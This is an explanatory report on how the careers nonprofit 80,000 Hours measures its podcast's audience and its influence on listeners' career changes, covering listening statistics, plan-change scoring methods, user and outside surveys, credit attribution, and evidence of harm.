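# How 80,000 Hours measures its podcast's reach and influence on listeners' careers

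## What the podcast is meant to achieve and how 80,000 Hours reviews it

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit, founded in 2011, that tries to help people do more good through their work. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. Donors fund its research, advice and job listings, which are free to use. It considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, but it aims to reach a much wider audience. For years it recommended work on a range of problems, including pandemics and poor decision-making in institutions. Since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into the safe development of advanced AI.

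*Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes several programmes, each with its own team: a website (with a book), a podcast, a video team, and a career services group that offers one-on-one advising, headhunts for employers and runs a job board. The *80,000 Hours review* for 2023 to mid-2025 sorts these by purpose. The website, podcast and videos mainly explain why and how someone might use their career to make advanced AI go well, while advising, headhunting and the job board mainly get people into particular roles. The podcast therefore comes early in a process that usually finishes elsewhere, which is a large part of why its effects are hard to measure.

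### The show and its hosts

The first episode came out in June 2017, according to *80,000 Hours Podcast*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, has been the main host ever since. In an interview about four years after the launch, released on the organisation's second podcast, *80k After Hours*, Wiblin said the show began out of laziness. He had been interviewing experts and laboriously condensing the interviews into articles, then realised he could just publish the recordings. Keiran Harris joined about 14 episodes in and became the producer.

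The interviews often run three hours or more. Wiblin said he could spend the last half hour on what a listener should do about the topic, even if only six people wanted to hear it, because the show is funded by donations and doesn't need to sell advertising.

Luisa Rodriguez, who had done research for the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, later became the second host. Castbox's *80,000 Hours Podcast* listing from late 2024 still credits Harris as producer, with Wiblin and Rodriguez as hosts. In 2025 Michelle Hutchinson, who had run the advising team, took over strategy for the podcast so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting. In *(Big reveal) Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast!*, Qureshi (2026) announced her move from writing for the organisation to hosting. The fourth host, Tom Reed, came from AI policy. Lawfare's *Tom Reed* profile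 lists earlier jobs at the research group GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. By August 2026 TuneIn's *80,000 Hours Podcast* page named all four. The podcast team had by then become the "studio team", according to De Santis's forum post that month advertising six jobs at 80,000 Hours.

### From listening to a new job

80,000 Hours intends for a podcast listener to spend many hours with an idea, start to wonder whether their own career fits it, perhaps talk to an advisor, and end up in a different job.

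In the *80k After Hours* interview, Wiblin said that some listeners get a different job, while others change what they study or start going to conferences. He had no count to hand. He added that the podcast often worked in combination with something else, such as the website or the effective altruism community. Harris said that most people listen for entertainment, but after a couple of years some of them see the world differently, and when a career decision comes up, working on AI looks like a real option. Harris compared each episode to a raffle ticket, since an interview about voting reform probably won't introduce a listener to their future career, but it might.

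In *Annual Review – December 2018*, 80,000 Hours (2019) expected the podcast's new audience to bring in many more strong applicants for one-on-one advice. Staff also reported that their most promising readers almost always needed some in-person contact before making one of the larger career changes. In the later interview, Harris said that a lot of people had changed careers "directly just from listening to the podcast", which doesn't fit well with the staff's report. Harris may have meant smaller changes, or things may have changed since 2018, when the show was only eighteen months old. But Harris was speaking informally and gave no cases, and Wiblin described the podcast in the same conversation as acting alongside other things, so that seems the safer picture of the normal case.

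Wiblin also thought that if a large audience spends many hours hearing how 80,000 Hours thinks about priorities, some of that thinking may influence how listeners do their existing work, how they see politics and what they tell other people. He guessed that this might matter more than the job changes, but admitted it was hard to substantiate.

The team has since put more emphasis on something like that second route. Hutchinson wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025) that the team wants the show to guide people's decisions in their current roles as well as their choice of where to work. When some long-time listeners complained in the comments that the show had become too narrow, Wiblin replied that "we're working with a different theory of change now". He suggested that an interview might persuade people who are not yet convinced that AI matters, give useful material to people who become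 convinced by other means, or improve understanding among those already in the field. The team also pays less attention to university students than it might, because students take longer to reach a job where they can act on what they hear.

This makes the show harder to evaluate. If a civil servant drafts a better rule after listening to an episode but stays in the same career, a count of job changes won't include her. De Santis wrote that the team regularly hears from listeners in government and at leading AI companies who find the interviews useful for their work. That is encouraging, but people who found an episode useless have little reason to write in.

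### One listener, measured

80,000 Hours looks for *plan changes*, meaning shifts in people's careers or career plans that the organisation helped to cause. Suppose Dana, an actuary, starts playing the podcast on her commute and listens for 60 hours over eighteen months, mostly to episodes about AI policy. She then applies for advising, the advisor introduces her to a think tank, and six months later she takes a job there, which counts as a plan change.

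The *counterfactual influence* of 80,000 Hours on a career move is the difference the organisation made compared with what would have happened without it. In the December 2018 review, staff said they typically discount this influence for the chance that the person would have made the move anyway, and for the chance that she would have reached an equally good role later, in which case 80,000 Hours only got her there sooner.

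With invented numbers, say Dana will spend ten years in AI policy. There is a 40% chance that she would have moved at the same moment regardless, because a former colleague already works at the think tank. Failing that, there is an even chance that she would have found her own way there three years later, and an even chance that she never would have. The expected gain in years of AI policy work is then

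0.6 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.9

instead of ten, a cut of 61%. Staff wrote that in real cases the cut could be 80% or more, but also 20% or less.

Splitting those 3.9 years between programmes is harder still. If Dana would never have applied for advising without the podcast, and would never have found the think tank without the advisor, then without either programme the whole 3.9 years would be lost. The podcast and advising teams could each truthfully claim the full gain, but adding their claims would give 7.8 years, double the actual gain.

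Dana's listening shows up in the podcast's statistics almost at once. Listening time is a *lead metric*, a quickly available figure that staff expect to precede career changes. Her new job counts towards a *lag metric*, a measure of the outcome itself, and appears only after a couple of years, and only if someone asks her. This delay is realistic: in the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Two-year review: 2021–2022* (2023), a member of the marketing staff put the average gap between first hearing of the organisation and making an important career change at about two years.

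Lead metrics are available early, but staff know that they are crude. Arden Koehler, who worked on the website, called engagement time "only a very rough proxy" in the same discussion. As an example, Koehler described the web team's decision in 2019 to stop updating its popular career guide in favour of newer material. Staff expected the newer material to have more impact on the people who read it, and accepted that reading time would fall, which it did dramatically. But the organisation's 2022 user survey found many people who credited the old guide with helping them change careers, including some who had discovered 80,000 Hours after the team had set the guide aside. Koehler was no longer sure that the decision had been right. The fall in reading time may have been a better indicator of the decision's effect than the staff's expectations were.

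### The reviews and why they shrank

80,000 Hours was reviewing its own work long before it had a podcast, and its *Organisational reviews* page goes back to a review of December 2012 to March 2013. The most useful reviews for the podcast begin with the annual review of December 2018, followed by those of December 2019 and November 2020. A single review then covered 2021 and 2022, and another covered 2023 to mid-2025. The organisation now says it publishes a shorter update every six months.

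The reviews shrank from 109 pages for 2019 to 42 for 2020 and 14 for 2021–2022, not counting appendices. Brenton Mayer, who had been in charge of impact evaluation until late 2022, gave these figures in March 2023 when a reader asked why no review had appeared for 2021. Mayer's main reason was that "these just take a really long time". Combining two years in one public review had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. The organisation had also not been fundraising in 2021, and had done a small internal review instead. Mayer regretted not announcing this at the time.

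Fundraising probably explains a good deal of the pattern. Staff wrote the December 2018 review on schedule but held it back until May 2019, after some of the largest donors had replied to them. They shared the November 2020 review privately with a couple of the biggest donors first, then published a version without the confidential parts in May 2021. These reviews were useful to people deciding whether to give. In 2025, when 80,000 Hours was not looking for money, staff considered publishing nothing. Fundraising doesn't explain the pattern perfectly, since the 14-page review of 2021–2022 did come with an appeal for funds.

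The review of 2023 to mid-2025 contains less self-criticism than the December 2018 review. The 2018 review has a long section on weaknesses, in which staff conceded that the programmes "could easily be much less cost-effective than we believe" and that they could easily count the people their content attracted but had trouble finding the people it put off. For the later review, 80,000 Hours chose what it called a minimal version, without opinionated reflections or future plans, and told readers that the brevity made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be". Staff explained that problems are harder to write about clearly and that the programme updates dealt mostly with 2025, which had been going relatively well.

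That warning applies to the podcast's entry, which is mostly about growth. Its one real reservation is that new YouTube viewers may be less engaged than the audience elsewhere. However, staff also reported in the review that paid advertising had not attracted promising users as cheaply as they wanted, and that they were cutting it back.

The half-yearly format gives even less detail. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 covers hiring and new episode formats in its podcast entry. The same document has firmer evidence for the job board, where a survey of 91 organisations helped staff learn of around 181 new placements.

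80,000 Hours does not seem to have published an update for the first half of 2026. In early September 2026, its list of reviews still stopped at the end of 2025. Its archive of the team's posts, which has entries up to November 2026, shows no newer update either. But the archive also lacks the update for late 2025, so it is only weak evidence that no newer one exists.

### Six kinds of evidence

80,000 Hours does most of its evaluation centrally, though individual programmes sometimes add their own. It weighs several sources of information according to their strengths. In the 2023 discussion, Mayer said the natural approach would be to find one number that the organisation could treat the way a company treats revenue, but Mayer had not managed to construct one strong enough to rely on. The review of 2021–2022 lists six sources, including two surveys run by outside groups. Open Philanthropy,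 a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran one, and independent researchers run the other, the EA Survey of people in the effective altruism community.

| Source | What it covers | Can it isolate the podcast? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy survey | What influenced people who work on, or take an interest in, large-scale risks | Yes: respondents could cite particular programmes |
| EA Survey | What drew people into effective altruism and helped them have an impact | Yes, at least in 2024, when the podcast had a result of its own |
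| 80,000 Hours user survey | Users' own accounts of how the organisation affected their careers | Yes, in principle: respondents named the programme that mattered most to a change |
| In-depth case studies | Detailed histories behind the top plan changes | Only person by person, and staff cannot publish the case studies |
| Usage data | Listening time, website visits, advising calls, job board clicks | Yes, but only as lead metrics |
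| Impressions of quality | What staff and outsiders think of the organisation's visible work | Yes, as opinion |

For the podcast, the two outside surveys probably deserve the most weight, because someone other than 80,000 Hours asks the questions. Hutchinson relied on both in 2025 to argue for a bigger podcast team. But both go to people who are already close to effective altruism or to work on large-scale risks, so they may miss the civil servant with the better rule.

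The case studies could in theory show exactly where the podcast influenced someone's decision. But when Mayer listed them in 2023, staff had not analysed them since 2020.

The podcast team also collects its own feedback through an advisory group, which Qureshi invited listeners to join. Members get a short survey after every episode, and the team uses their answers to choose guests and topics and decide how to structure interviews. The surveys are good evidence of what keen listeners like, but they will rarely show that somebody changed jobs two years later. In August 2026, nine years into the show, De Santis advertised a post on the studio team for someone to take on important projects that "currently fall between the cracks", and the first example was evaluating the impact of episodes.

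## Counting the podcast's audience

Before 80,000 Hours can work out whether the podcast changed someone's career, it needs some idea of how many people listen and how much of the show they hear. It can use several measures, which can give conflicting results.

### What the measures count

A subscriber is an account that follows the show on an app such as Spotify. The subscriber count excludes everyone who plays episodes without following the show. It includes people who lost interest years ago, and someone who follows the show on two apps may be counted twice.

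Downloads are an even looser measure, because many apps fetch new episodes automatically and some are never played. In a 2018 update, 80,000 Hours reported almost 12,000 subscribers, "though imperfectly measured", and an average of 10,300 downloads a week, or roughly 175,000 over the four months the update covered. The show released nine episodes in that time, so if every subscriber had downloaded each one once, the total would have been about 108,000. The rest must have come from older episodes, repeat downloads or people who didn't subscribe.

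Listening hours are more informative, since an unplayed file adds nothing to them. But 60 hours could come from one devoted listener or from 60 people who each listened for an hour, and only the devoted listener is much like Dana, the invented actuary. Hours also depend on episode length. In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours planned to try explainers spoken straight to camera. If these are shorter than the interviews, they will add fewer hours even if just as many people watch to the end.

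The share of an episode that people hear is a better sign of interest. In the December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that the average listener who started an episode heard over half of it, although many episodes ran for two or three hours. But the average would also be just over half if 50% of listeners finished a three-hour interview and the other 50% left after ten minutes. The figure also excludes people who saw the title and skipped the episode.

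80,000 Hours released 34 podcast episodes in 2018, and the podcast grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers. Website traffic stayed level that year at 1.6 million unique visitors, but monthly engagement time rose 60%, which staff attributed to the podcast. Counting hours gives long interviews more weight than short website visits. In 2024 the podcast made up about 65% of the engagement hours that 80,000 Hours counted across its content, while the website made up 27%, from 6.6 million visits of about a minute and a half each.

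A YouTube view shows that somebody started a video, but not how long they watched. OutlierKit's *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis*, an automated report from a company that sells YouTube statistics, put the organisation's main channel at 9.9 million views in September 2026. About a quarter came from a single explainer on whether AI could wipe out humanity, which isn't a podcast interview. The average video on the channel had 22,000 views, but OutlierKit's figures imply that the typical recent video had about 3,400.

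### Growth from 2020 to 2024

80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives the longest run of podcast figures, with interviews, listening hours and subscribers for each year. The last column here divides hours by subscribers.

| Year | Interviews | Listening hours | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 |
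| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 |

Staff described these figures as current best guesses and warned that some differ from those in earlier reviews because their tracking methods had changed. The revisions seem to have left the overall growth about the same. In its 2021–2022 review, 80,000 Hours reported that listening time in 2022 was twice that of 2020, and in the table it is 2.1 times. Treating the 15,000 subscribers of 2018 as an earlier point in the same series would be riskier, since staff may have counted them differently.

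Between 2020 and 2024, listening hours grew by a factor of 2.9 and subscribers by a factor of 3.1. Hours per subscriber rose from 4.0 in 2020 to 4.8 in 2021, then fell every year, to 3.8 in 2024. So the growth in hours came from a larger audience rather than from more listening per subscriber.

The ratio is rough, partly because people who don't subscribe also listen. The hours also cover all of the podcast's feeds, while the subscriber counts cover only the original one, on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube. This may explain some of the rise in 2021. In the *80k After Hours* interview, recorded around that time, Harris mentioned a separate feed of ten selected episodes, launched a few months earlier, that was getting "a lot of listens". Those plays would have added hours without adding subscribers to the original feed.

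The subscriber counts may also date from the end of each year, in which case they include people who had only just signed up and had little time to listen. Dividing by the average of each year's opening and closing counts gives 5.3 hours per subscriber in 2021, 5.4 in 2022, 4.4 in 2023 and 4.2 in 2024, so the figure still falls after 2022.

Metaculus' *How long will it take to listen to every episode* (2020), a question on a forecasting site, resolved at about 60.5 for the year's episodes. The unit is presumably hours, which would fit 24 interviews of about two and a half hours each. The average subscriber listened for about four hours in 2020, and therefore heard about 7% of the year's output. If people who started an episode still heard at least half of it, as in 2018, four hours amounts to about three episodes at most, so most subscribers must have skipped most episodes.

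The average doesn't show how unevenly people listened. If about 2,100 people had listened to every minute of the 2020 episodes and nobody else had listened, the total would have been the same. The real audience was surely more mixed, but Dana's 60 hours over eighteen months would put her at ten times the average for 2020, and 80,000 Hours' published totals don't show how many people listen that much. Wiblin guessed in the *80k After Hours* interview that "perhaps a couple of hundred people in the entire world" were extremely keen on the show.

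### The move to video

In late 2024 the podcast team adopted what 80,000 Hours calls a video-first strategy. Listening time rose 22% that year, and the organisation credited video because listening on audio platforms such as Spotify and Apple Podcasts had stayed mostly flat. The figures roughly fit this explanation, since YouTube accounted for about 75,000 hours in 2024, or 20% of the total, and the total grew by about 69,000 hours. That is a lot of growth for a change made late in the year, so YouTube was probably already attracting viewers before video became the priority.

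But the team also released 45% more interviews in 2024 than in 2023. If audio listening barely moved, the extra interviews may mostly have taken listening time from other episodes, although audio listening might have fallen without them. Even with YouTube included, hours per interview fell from about 9,900 to 8,300. Those hours include plays of old episodes, so they don't give a true audience per episode, but the drop gives little reason to think that audio listeners wanted more interviews.

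Growth sped up in 2025. The podcast beat its monthly record for engagement time by 43% in March and again by 59% in June. By then YouTube accounted for 64% of engagement time, and the annualised total for 2025 was 560,000 hours, about 50% more than in 2024. The monthly figures exclude the organisation's separate video programme, whose first long video drew millions of views.

A jump from 20% to 64% could mean that audio listeners were switching to video, but there probably wasn't much switching. The average month in 2024 had about 31,000 hours, some 25,000 of them outside YouTube, and the best month before 2025 can't have been worse than that average. If the June gain is relative to March, the June total was at least

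31,240 × 1.43 × 1.59 ≈ 71,000 hours

and the 36% outside YouTube was at least 25,500 hours, slightly more than in an average month of 2024. The new viewing seems to have come on top of the old listening.

Subscriber numbers are becoming a worse guide to the podcast's audience. In *Changes to the 80k podcast* (November 2025), Hutchinson gave a total of about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, 28% more than the 2024 count. Annualised hours had already grown by 49% by June. A team member explained in the comments that most of the past year's growth had come from YouTube, where people rarely find new episodes through a subscription.

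Newer figures are hard to compare with the 127,000. OutlierKit counted 82,400 subscribers on the main YouTube channel in September 2026, up from at most about 50,000 in the summer of 2025. That count covers only one platform and includes people who subscribed for other videos. In August 2026 De Santis wrote only that the interviews reach "tens of thousands of people", a phrase Wiblin had used in the *80k After Hours* interview about five years earlier.

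Using the minimum figures above, people spent 2.3 times as many hours with the podcast in June 2025 as in an average month of 2024. This may overstate the growth, because staff thought in the 2025 review that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than audio listeners. If an hour on YouTube counts as half an hour of audio, the figure falls to 1.7, and if YouTube hours aren't counted at all, there was hardly any increase.

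The team member who described YouTube in the comments on *Changes to the 80k podcast* said the audience there might "turn out to be much worse", in which case the team might focus on making better episodes rather than more of them. Wiblin saw an advantage in YouTube's recommendations. An interview that repeats familiar points about AI would bore a regular subscriber, but YouTube could recommend it to people who have never heard those points and might be persuaded by them.

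Wiblin may be right, since a viewer who knows nothing about the subject has more to learn than someone on their hundredth episode. But a person who watches one interview and never comes back hears far less than Dana's 60 hours. 80,000 Hours didn't include figures in the review for how many YouTube viewers return or how long they stay. Its disappointing results with paid advertising are also a reason for caution.

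### Asking regular listeners

Usage data can show that people left an episode halfway through, but not why. The podcast's advisory group, which dates back to at least 2018, can help explain this. In *Join an advisory group reacting to 80,000 Hours Podcast episodes*, an invitation to regular listeners, Wiblin (2024) asked members to review only the episodes they "would have listened to or watched anyway". Qureshi repeated this request in 2026.

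The rule is sensible because it keeps members from sitting through an interview out of duty and then judging it differently from an ordinary listener. But members who find a topic unappealing don't rate the episode, so an interview with narrow appeal could get excellent scores from the few who chose it. The number of replies therefore matters as well as the ratings.

In the 2018 update, 80,000 Hours compared the advisory group's favourite episodes with usage data. By a combination of downloads, listening time and completion, the most successful of the nine new episodes was an interview with Spencer Greenberg about answering everyday questions scientifically, followed by Tara Mac Aulay on "the audacity to fix things". The group ranked the same two highest, in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings of nine episodes would have the same top two, in either order, only one time in 36, so the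 group's taste was probably fairly close to the wider audience's. Amanda Askell's episode on moral empathy came third in the usage data, while James Snowden's and David Roodman's tied for third in the group's ranking.

Harris said in the *80k After Hours* interview that an episode about a colleague's mental health had become the show's most popular ever, "based on user feedback and listening time". Harris had expected the episode to be popular because of the user survey, and wanted to cover the subject more after seeing the response.

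Complaints can reveal problems that audience figures would miss. Harris estimated that 30% of the negative feedback was about Wiblin talking too fast, but took the charge of elitism more seriously. Some listeners heard about AI research they could never do themselves and wondered whether they still had anything to offer. They might keep listening for years, so their doubts wouldn't show up in the total hours listened.

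Popularity isn't the team's only aim. In the comments on *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Wiblin wrote that the best strategy "may well involve the show being less interesting in general". He gave the example of an AI policy podcast that he thought was duller than the old 80,000 Hours show but very influential. If he is right, a good episode for policy staff could disappoint many of the people who fill in the forms. The advisory group is made up of regular listeners who volunteered, so it may also be a poor guide to what newer viewers on YouTube think.

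## Tracing career changes to the podcast

Audience figures can't show whether anyone changed jobs, so 80,000 Hours surveys users and follows up with people it has advised, then estimates how much of each change it caused. It has followed up with some people for years, according to a staff reply in *How do you decide who to advise?*, a forum discussion about the advising service. It overhauled the process in 2019 after finding that it had been giving itself too much credit.

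### Points for changing careers

Before the overhaul, staff scored plan changes in impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC) points. A change counted if someone told staff that they had shifted their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then gave the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much good they expected it to do, and added up the points from all the changes.

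In an appendix to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described typical career changes and how it scored them. Someone who became an AI strategy researcher, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours, counted for 100 points. A student starting a graduate degree aimed at AI safety might count for 10, because they had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a 100-point job. About a quarter of the 1-point changes involved people who had pledged part of their income through Giving What We Can.

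Staff recorded 2,211 points in 2017 and 1,713 in 2018. The biggest reason for the drop was one person whose career change had reached the 1,000-point level in 2017. 80,000 Hours calculated that the total would have grown by 31% without that person. The count of small changes also depended on how hard staff looked for them. After they removed several prominent survey appeals from the website, the number of people filling in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and the number of 1-point changes fell by 23%.

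A worse problem emerged in 2019, when Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls this the most important mistake the organisation found that year. Staff had been especially optimistic about their influence on people with ties to the effective altruism community, which often helps its members change careers without input from 80,000 Hours.

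This could easily have happened with Dana. Staff put her expected gain at 3.9 years of AI policy work, partly because a former colleague at the think tank might have brought her in anyway. If nobody had asked about the colleague, they would have put it at 6.5 years. Staff also found that they had overvalued speeding up career changes, because someone like Dana would have brought three more years of experience if she had arrived three years later.

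### Case studies and criteria

Staff spent about one person's working year building two replacements. For the largest changes, they write detailed case studies, asking what else influenced the person and what would have happened otherwise. They also use these case studies to produce the *DIPY*, an estimate of career impact.

Brenton Mayer thought the DIPY was the closest 80,000 Hours had come to a single measure of success, but in the comments on its 2021–2022 review he listed major faults with the measure. The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. They depend on judgement calls, and raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. In most cases 80,000 Hours staff question the person directly, and the person may want to please them. Mayer added that DIPYs capture only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and ignore side effects.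 DIPYs are also a poor guide to today's podcast, because the last known round of case studies dates from 2020, when the show had about a third of the subscribers it had in 2024.

The other replacement is the *criteria-based plan change*, or CBPC. It counts survey respondents who took a different job or graduate course and who estimate at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This is quicker and leaves less room for raters to disagree, but it gives a modest job move the same weight as a transformative one.

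In the November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 CBPCs and 11 net additions to its list of top plan changes. Staff concluded that they had probably caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Their leading explanation was that rapid growth up to 2017 had reached a new audience, and the people who were easiest to help had already changed course.

The podcast's audience almost quadrupled in 2018, and staff wrote at the time that they would be surprised if the extra listening didn't lead to more highly rated plan changes over the coming years. By 2020 there was no sign of a surge in these changes. This wasn't a fair test, since many listeners who started in 2018 wouldn't have changed jobs by then, and other programmes may have done worse over the same period. But it is a reason not to assume that career changes rise in proportion to listening hours.

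### The 2022 user survey

80,000 Hours surveyed its users again in 2022 and got 2,138 responses. 1,021 respondents said the organisation had increased the impact of their career, and 26 said it had reduced it. Staff found 266 CBPCs among the 1,021. They judged 19 to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual influence and another 69 to be moderately impressive, leaving two thirds in neither group.

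Because the threshold is only 30%, the 266 CBPCs represent fewer than 266 careers changed by 80,000 Hours. If every respondent had put the chance at exactly 30%, the expected number of changes that depended on the organisation would be about 80. The true figure is presumably higher, since some people will have been surer, although Cotra's interviews suggest that people may overstate the organisation's role until they are questioned closely.

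Respondents most often named the website as the most important programme for their change, so the podcast came second at best. The old career guide probably contributed a good deal to the website's result, since more than a quarter of the people with CBPCs who discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 mentioned the guide.

The percentages from this survey don't describe typical users, let alone typical listeners, because 80,000 Hours sought out people it had helped as well as inviting anyone who had ever read an article or heard an episode. According to a summary it prepared for the Centre for Effective Altruism, staff promoted the survey three times in the newsletter and twice on the podcast. They also emailed everyone they had advised, people who had told them about getting a job with their help, and people whose plan changes they had already rated. Team leads wrote personally to people their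 programmes had affected.

The survey is useful for finding career changes but not for estimating how common they are. For example, if 200 of 10,000 users changed jobs because of 80,000 Hours, the true rate is 2%. If half of those 200 answered the survey, but only 5% of everyone else did, there would be 100 replies from the first group and 490 from the second, so the rate among respondents would be 17%.

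But the survey may also understate the podcast's share relative to the website's. In 2019 staff learned that survey appeals on the podcast were much less effective than appeals in the newsletter, presumably because someone driving to work can't fill in a 20-minute form. They also found that people who had changed plans were much more likely to report it if they subscribed to the newsletter. A listener who never signed up for emails could easily change jobs without 80,000 Hours finding out.

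The wording of an appeal can also affect who replies. In one notice on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, staff asked people to answer an annual survey if the organisation had "somehow contributed to" their life or career plans. Listeners who had enjoyed the show for years without changing anything had little reason to respond. The 2022 invitation was broader, but a coding error kept a significant part of the audience from seeing 14 key questions, and staff had to email those people again.

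### What the outside surveys found

The podcast does better in Open Philanthropy's survey. In 2023, 45% of respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast, a higher share than for any other programme. Respondents could choose more than one programme.

The 45% is a share of the people whom 80,000 Hours had influenced, not of everyone who answered. Suppose 200 people take the survey, 80 of them say 80,000 Hours influenced them significantly, and 36 of those 80 cite the podcast. That is 45% of the 80 but 18% of the 200. The 45% is also not the podcast's share of the credit, because one person can cite several programmes. If 32 of the same 80 people cite the website and 28 cite advising, the three programmes have 96 citations from 80 people.

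This may also be why the podcast came first here while the website came first in the user survey. The user survey asked which programme had mattered most to a change. A show that many people find helpful but few consider decisive would do well on Open Philanthropy's question and badly on that one. The surveys also reached different people. Open Philanthropy's respondents were already interested in large-scale risks, so a three-hour interview with a specialist may suit them better than the average user of the website.

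In the 2022 EA Survey, 11.0% of respondents picked the podcast as one of up to three things that had most increased their ability to have a positive impact. Some respondents had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours and might be expected to favour the organisation. Excluding all of them, which the researchers considered an over-correction, lowered the podcast's share to 9.3% and the website's from 14.6% to 10.4%. The podcast's result therefore depends less on 80,000 Hours' own promotion of the survey than the website's does.

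The podcast's share was lower in 2022 than in 2020, but the researchers had narrowed the question, which originally had no time limit, to the previous 12 months. Someone whose views shifted because of the podcast in 2019 could have named it in 2020 but not in 2022. The shares for books, local groups and the 80,000 Hours website also fell. However, the shares for conferences and 80,000 Hours' advising rose slightly despite the narrower question, so the podcast seems to have declined somewhat relative to them as a recent influence.

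Figures for the whole organisation are much higher. The same survey, Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, found that 58.0% of respondents considered 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours reported that the share was 59% in 2024 and that 34% named the organisation among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. Both 2024 figures can include people who have only used the job board, so they don't measure the podcast's own influence.

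Few people seem to discover effective altruism through the show. In the comments on *EA Survey 2022*, one of the survey's researchers counted the podcasts where people had first heard of effective altruism. The writer Sam Harris's show made up 62.6% of the mentions, leaving at most 37.4% for all other shows combined, including the 80,000 Hours Podcast. In 2018, 80,000 Hours staff thought their podcast was one of the best ways to introduce people to effective altruism, and they may have been right about the quality of the introduction.

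### Dividing the credit

Even an honest listener may not know what changed their mind. The appendix to the 2018 review lists what people named as the most significant cause of their plan change. The number of people who gave each answer was as follows.

| Most significant cause | 10-point changes, 2018 | 100-point changes, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading online research | 21 | 2 |
| One-on-one advising | 12 | 5 |
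| Talking to someone in the community | 2 | 4 |
| Speaking informally to staff | 1 | 1 |
| Attending an event | 0 | 1 |
| Using the decision tool or job board | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 13 |

More than half of the people who made 10-point changes named online research, but 11 of the 13 who made 100-point changes named some form of personal contact. The sample is tiny, but the result fits what staff said in the review, that promising readers almost always need such contact before a large change. Similarly, in the 2022 EA Survey, highly engaged respondents were more likely to name personal contacts and advising, while less engaged ones were more likely to name the podcast.

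The 2018 figures don't list the podcast separately. Users had only just begun to mention it in the impact survey, and some listeners may have thought of it as online research.

Habiba Islam's story, which staff published in the same appendix, is one of the few that mention the podcast. Islam attended an 80,000 Hours presentation as an Oxford student in 2011, talked to Will MacAskill afterwards and pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. She then trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours each encouraged her to apply for an administrative job supporting two research institutes at Oxford. After talking to staff and listening to the podcast, especially an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, she decided she was happy to work on improving the long-run future and took the job.

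The podcast clearly played some part in Islam's career change, but it came seven years after the first contact and around the same time as two invitations to apply. Without hearing Ord, she might still have taken the job, or she might have hesitated and let the deadline pass. Staff thought it unlikely that she would have considered the role without 80,000 Hours, but that judgement covers the whole organisation rather than just the podcast.

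Asking what would have happened without each programme doesn't solve the problem. In Dana's case, it credited the podcast and advising teams with the full gain each, because she needed both. In the appendix, staff described the opposite case, where either of two groups could have persuaded someone alone. Removing one would change nothing, so neither would get any credit. Suppose Dana had heard from both the podcast and a friend, and either alone would have persuaded her to leave her job as an actuary for AI policy. This method would put the influence of both at zero. Staff had looked at other ways of sharing credit and found major complications or drawbacks in all of them.

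Their rule of thumb for estimating what advising alone contributed was to take the number of plan changes it had discovered or partly caused and divide by two or three. That leaves between half and two thirds of the credit for everything else 80,000 Hours does, including the podcast. They gave no rule for dividing the remainder.

### Evidence of harm

About 1% of respondents to the 2022 user survey said 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact. Their main complaints were that it had demoralised them or led them into careers that didn't suit them. The real share is probably higher, because someone who found the advice demoralising is unlikely to have stayed on the mailing list and spent 20 minutes on a survey. Staff began formally recording negative plan changes only in 2018. They had recorded five by the end of that year and expected they had missed others.

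The podcast's best-known embarrassment is its interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. 80,000 Hours had also presented him on its website as a model of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors later charged him. 80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted featuring him so prominently and regretted parts of how it had handled the episode. It changed its vetting for such stories but kept the episode's page online, with notes about the collapse.

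Neither the points nor the CBPCs would have revealed this kind of harm in time. Under the 2018 guidelines, starting to earn to give with a realistic chance of making over $1 million a year was a standard example of a 100-point change. A listener who had joined FTX because of the interview and answered a survey six months before the collapse would probably have said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff would have counted a CBPC.

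People can also act on a message that staff did not intend. In early 2020 Mayer informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community. They overestimated, by a factor of two to five, how highly 80,000 Hours staff valued careers in AI relative to other work on the long-term future. A listener with that impression might have turned down a good job in pandemic prevention. To help correct it, staff released a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel that aired concerns about the focus on AI.

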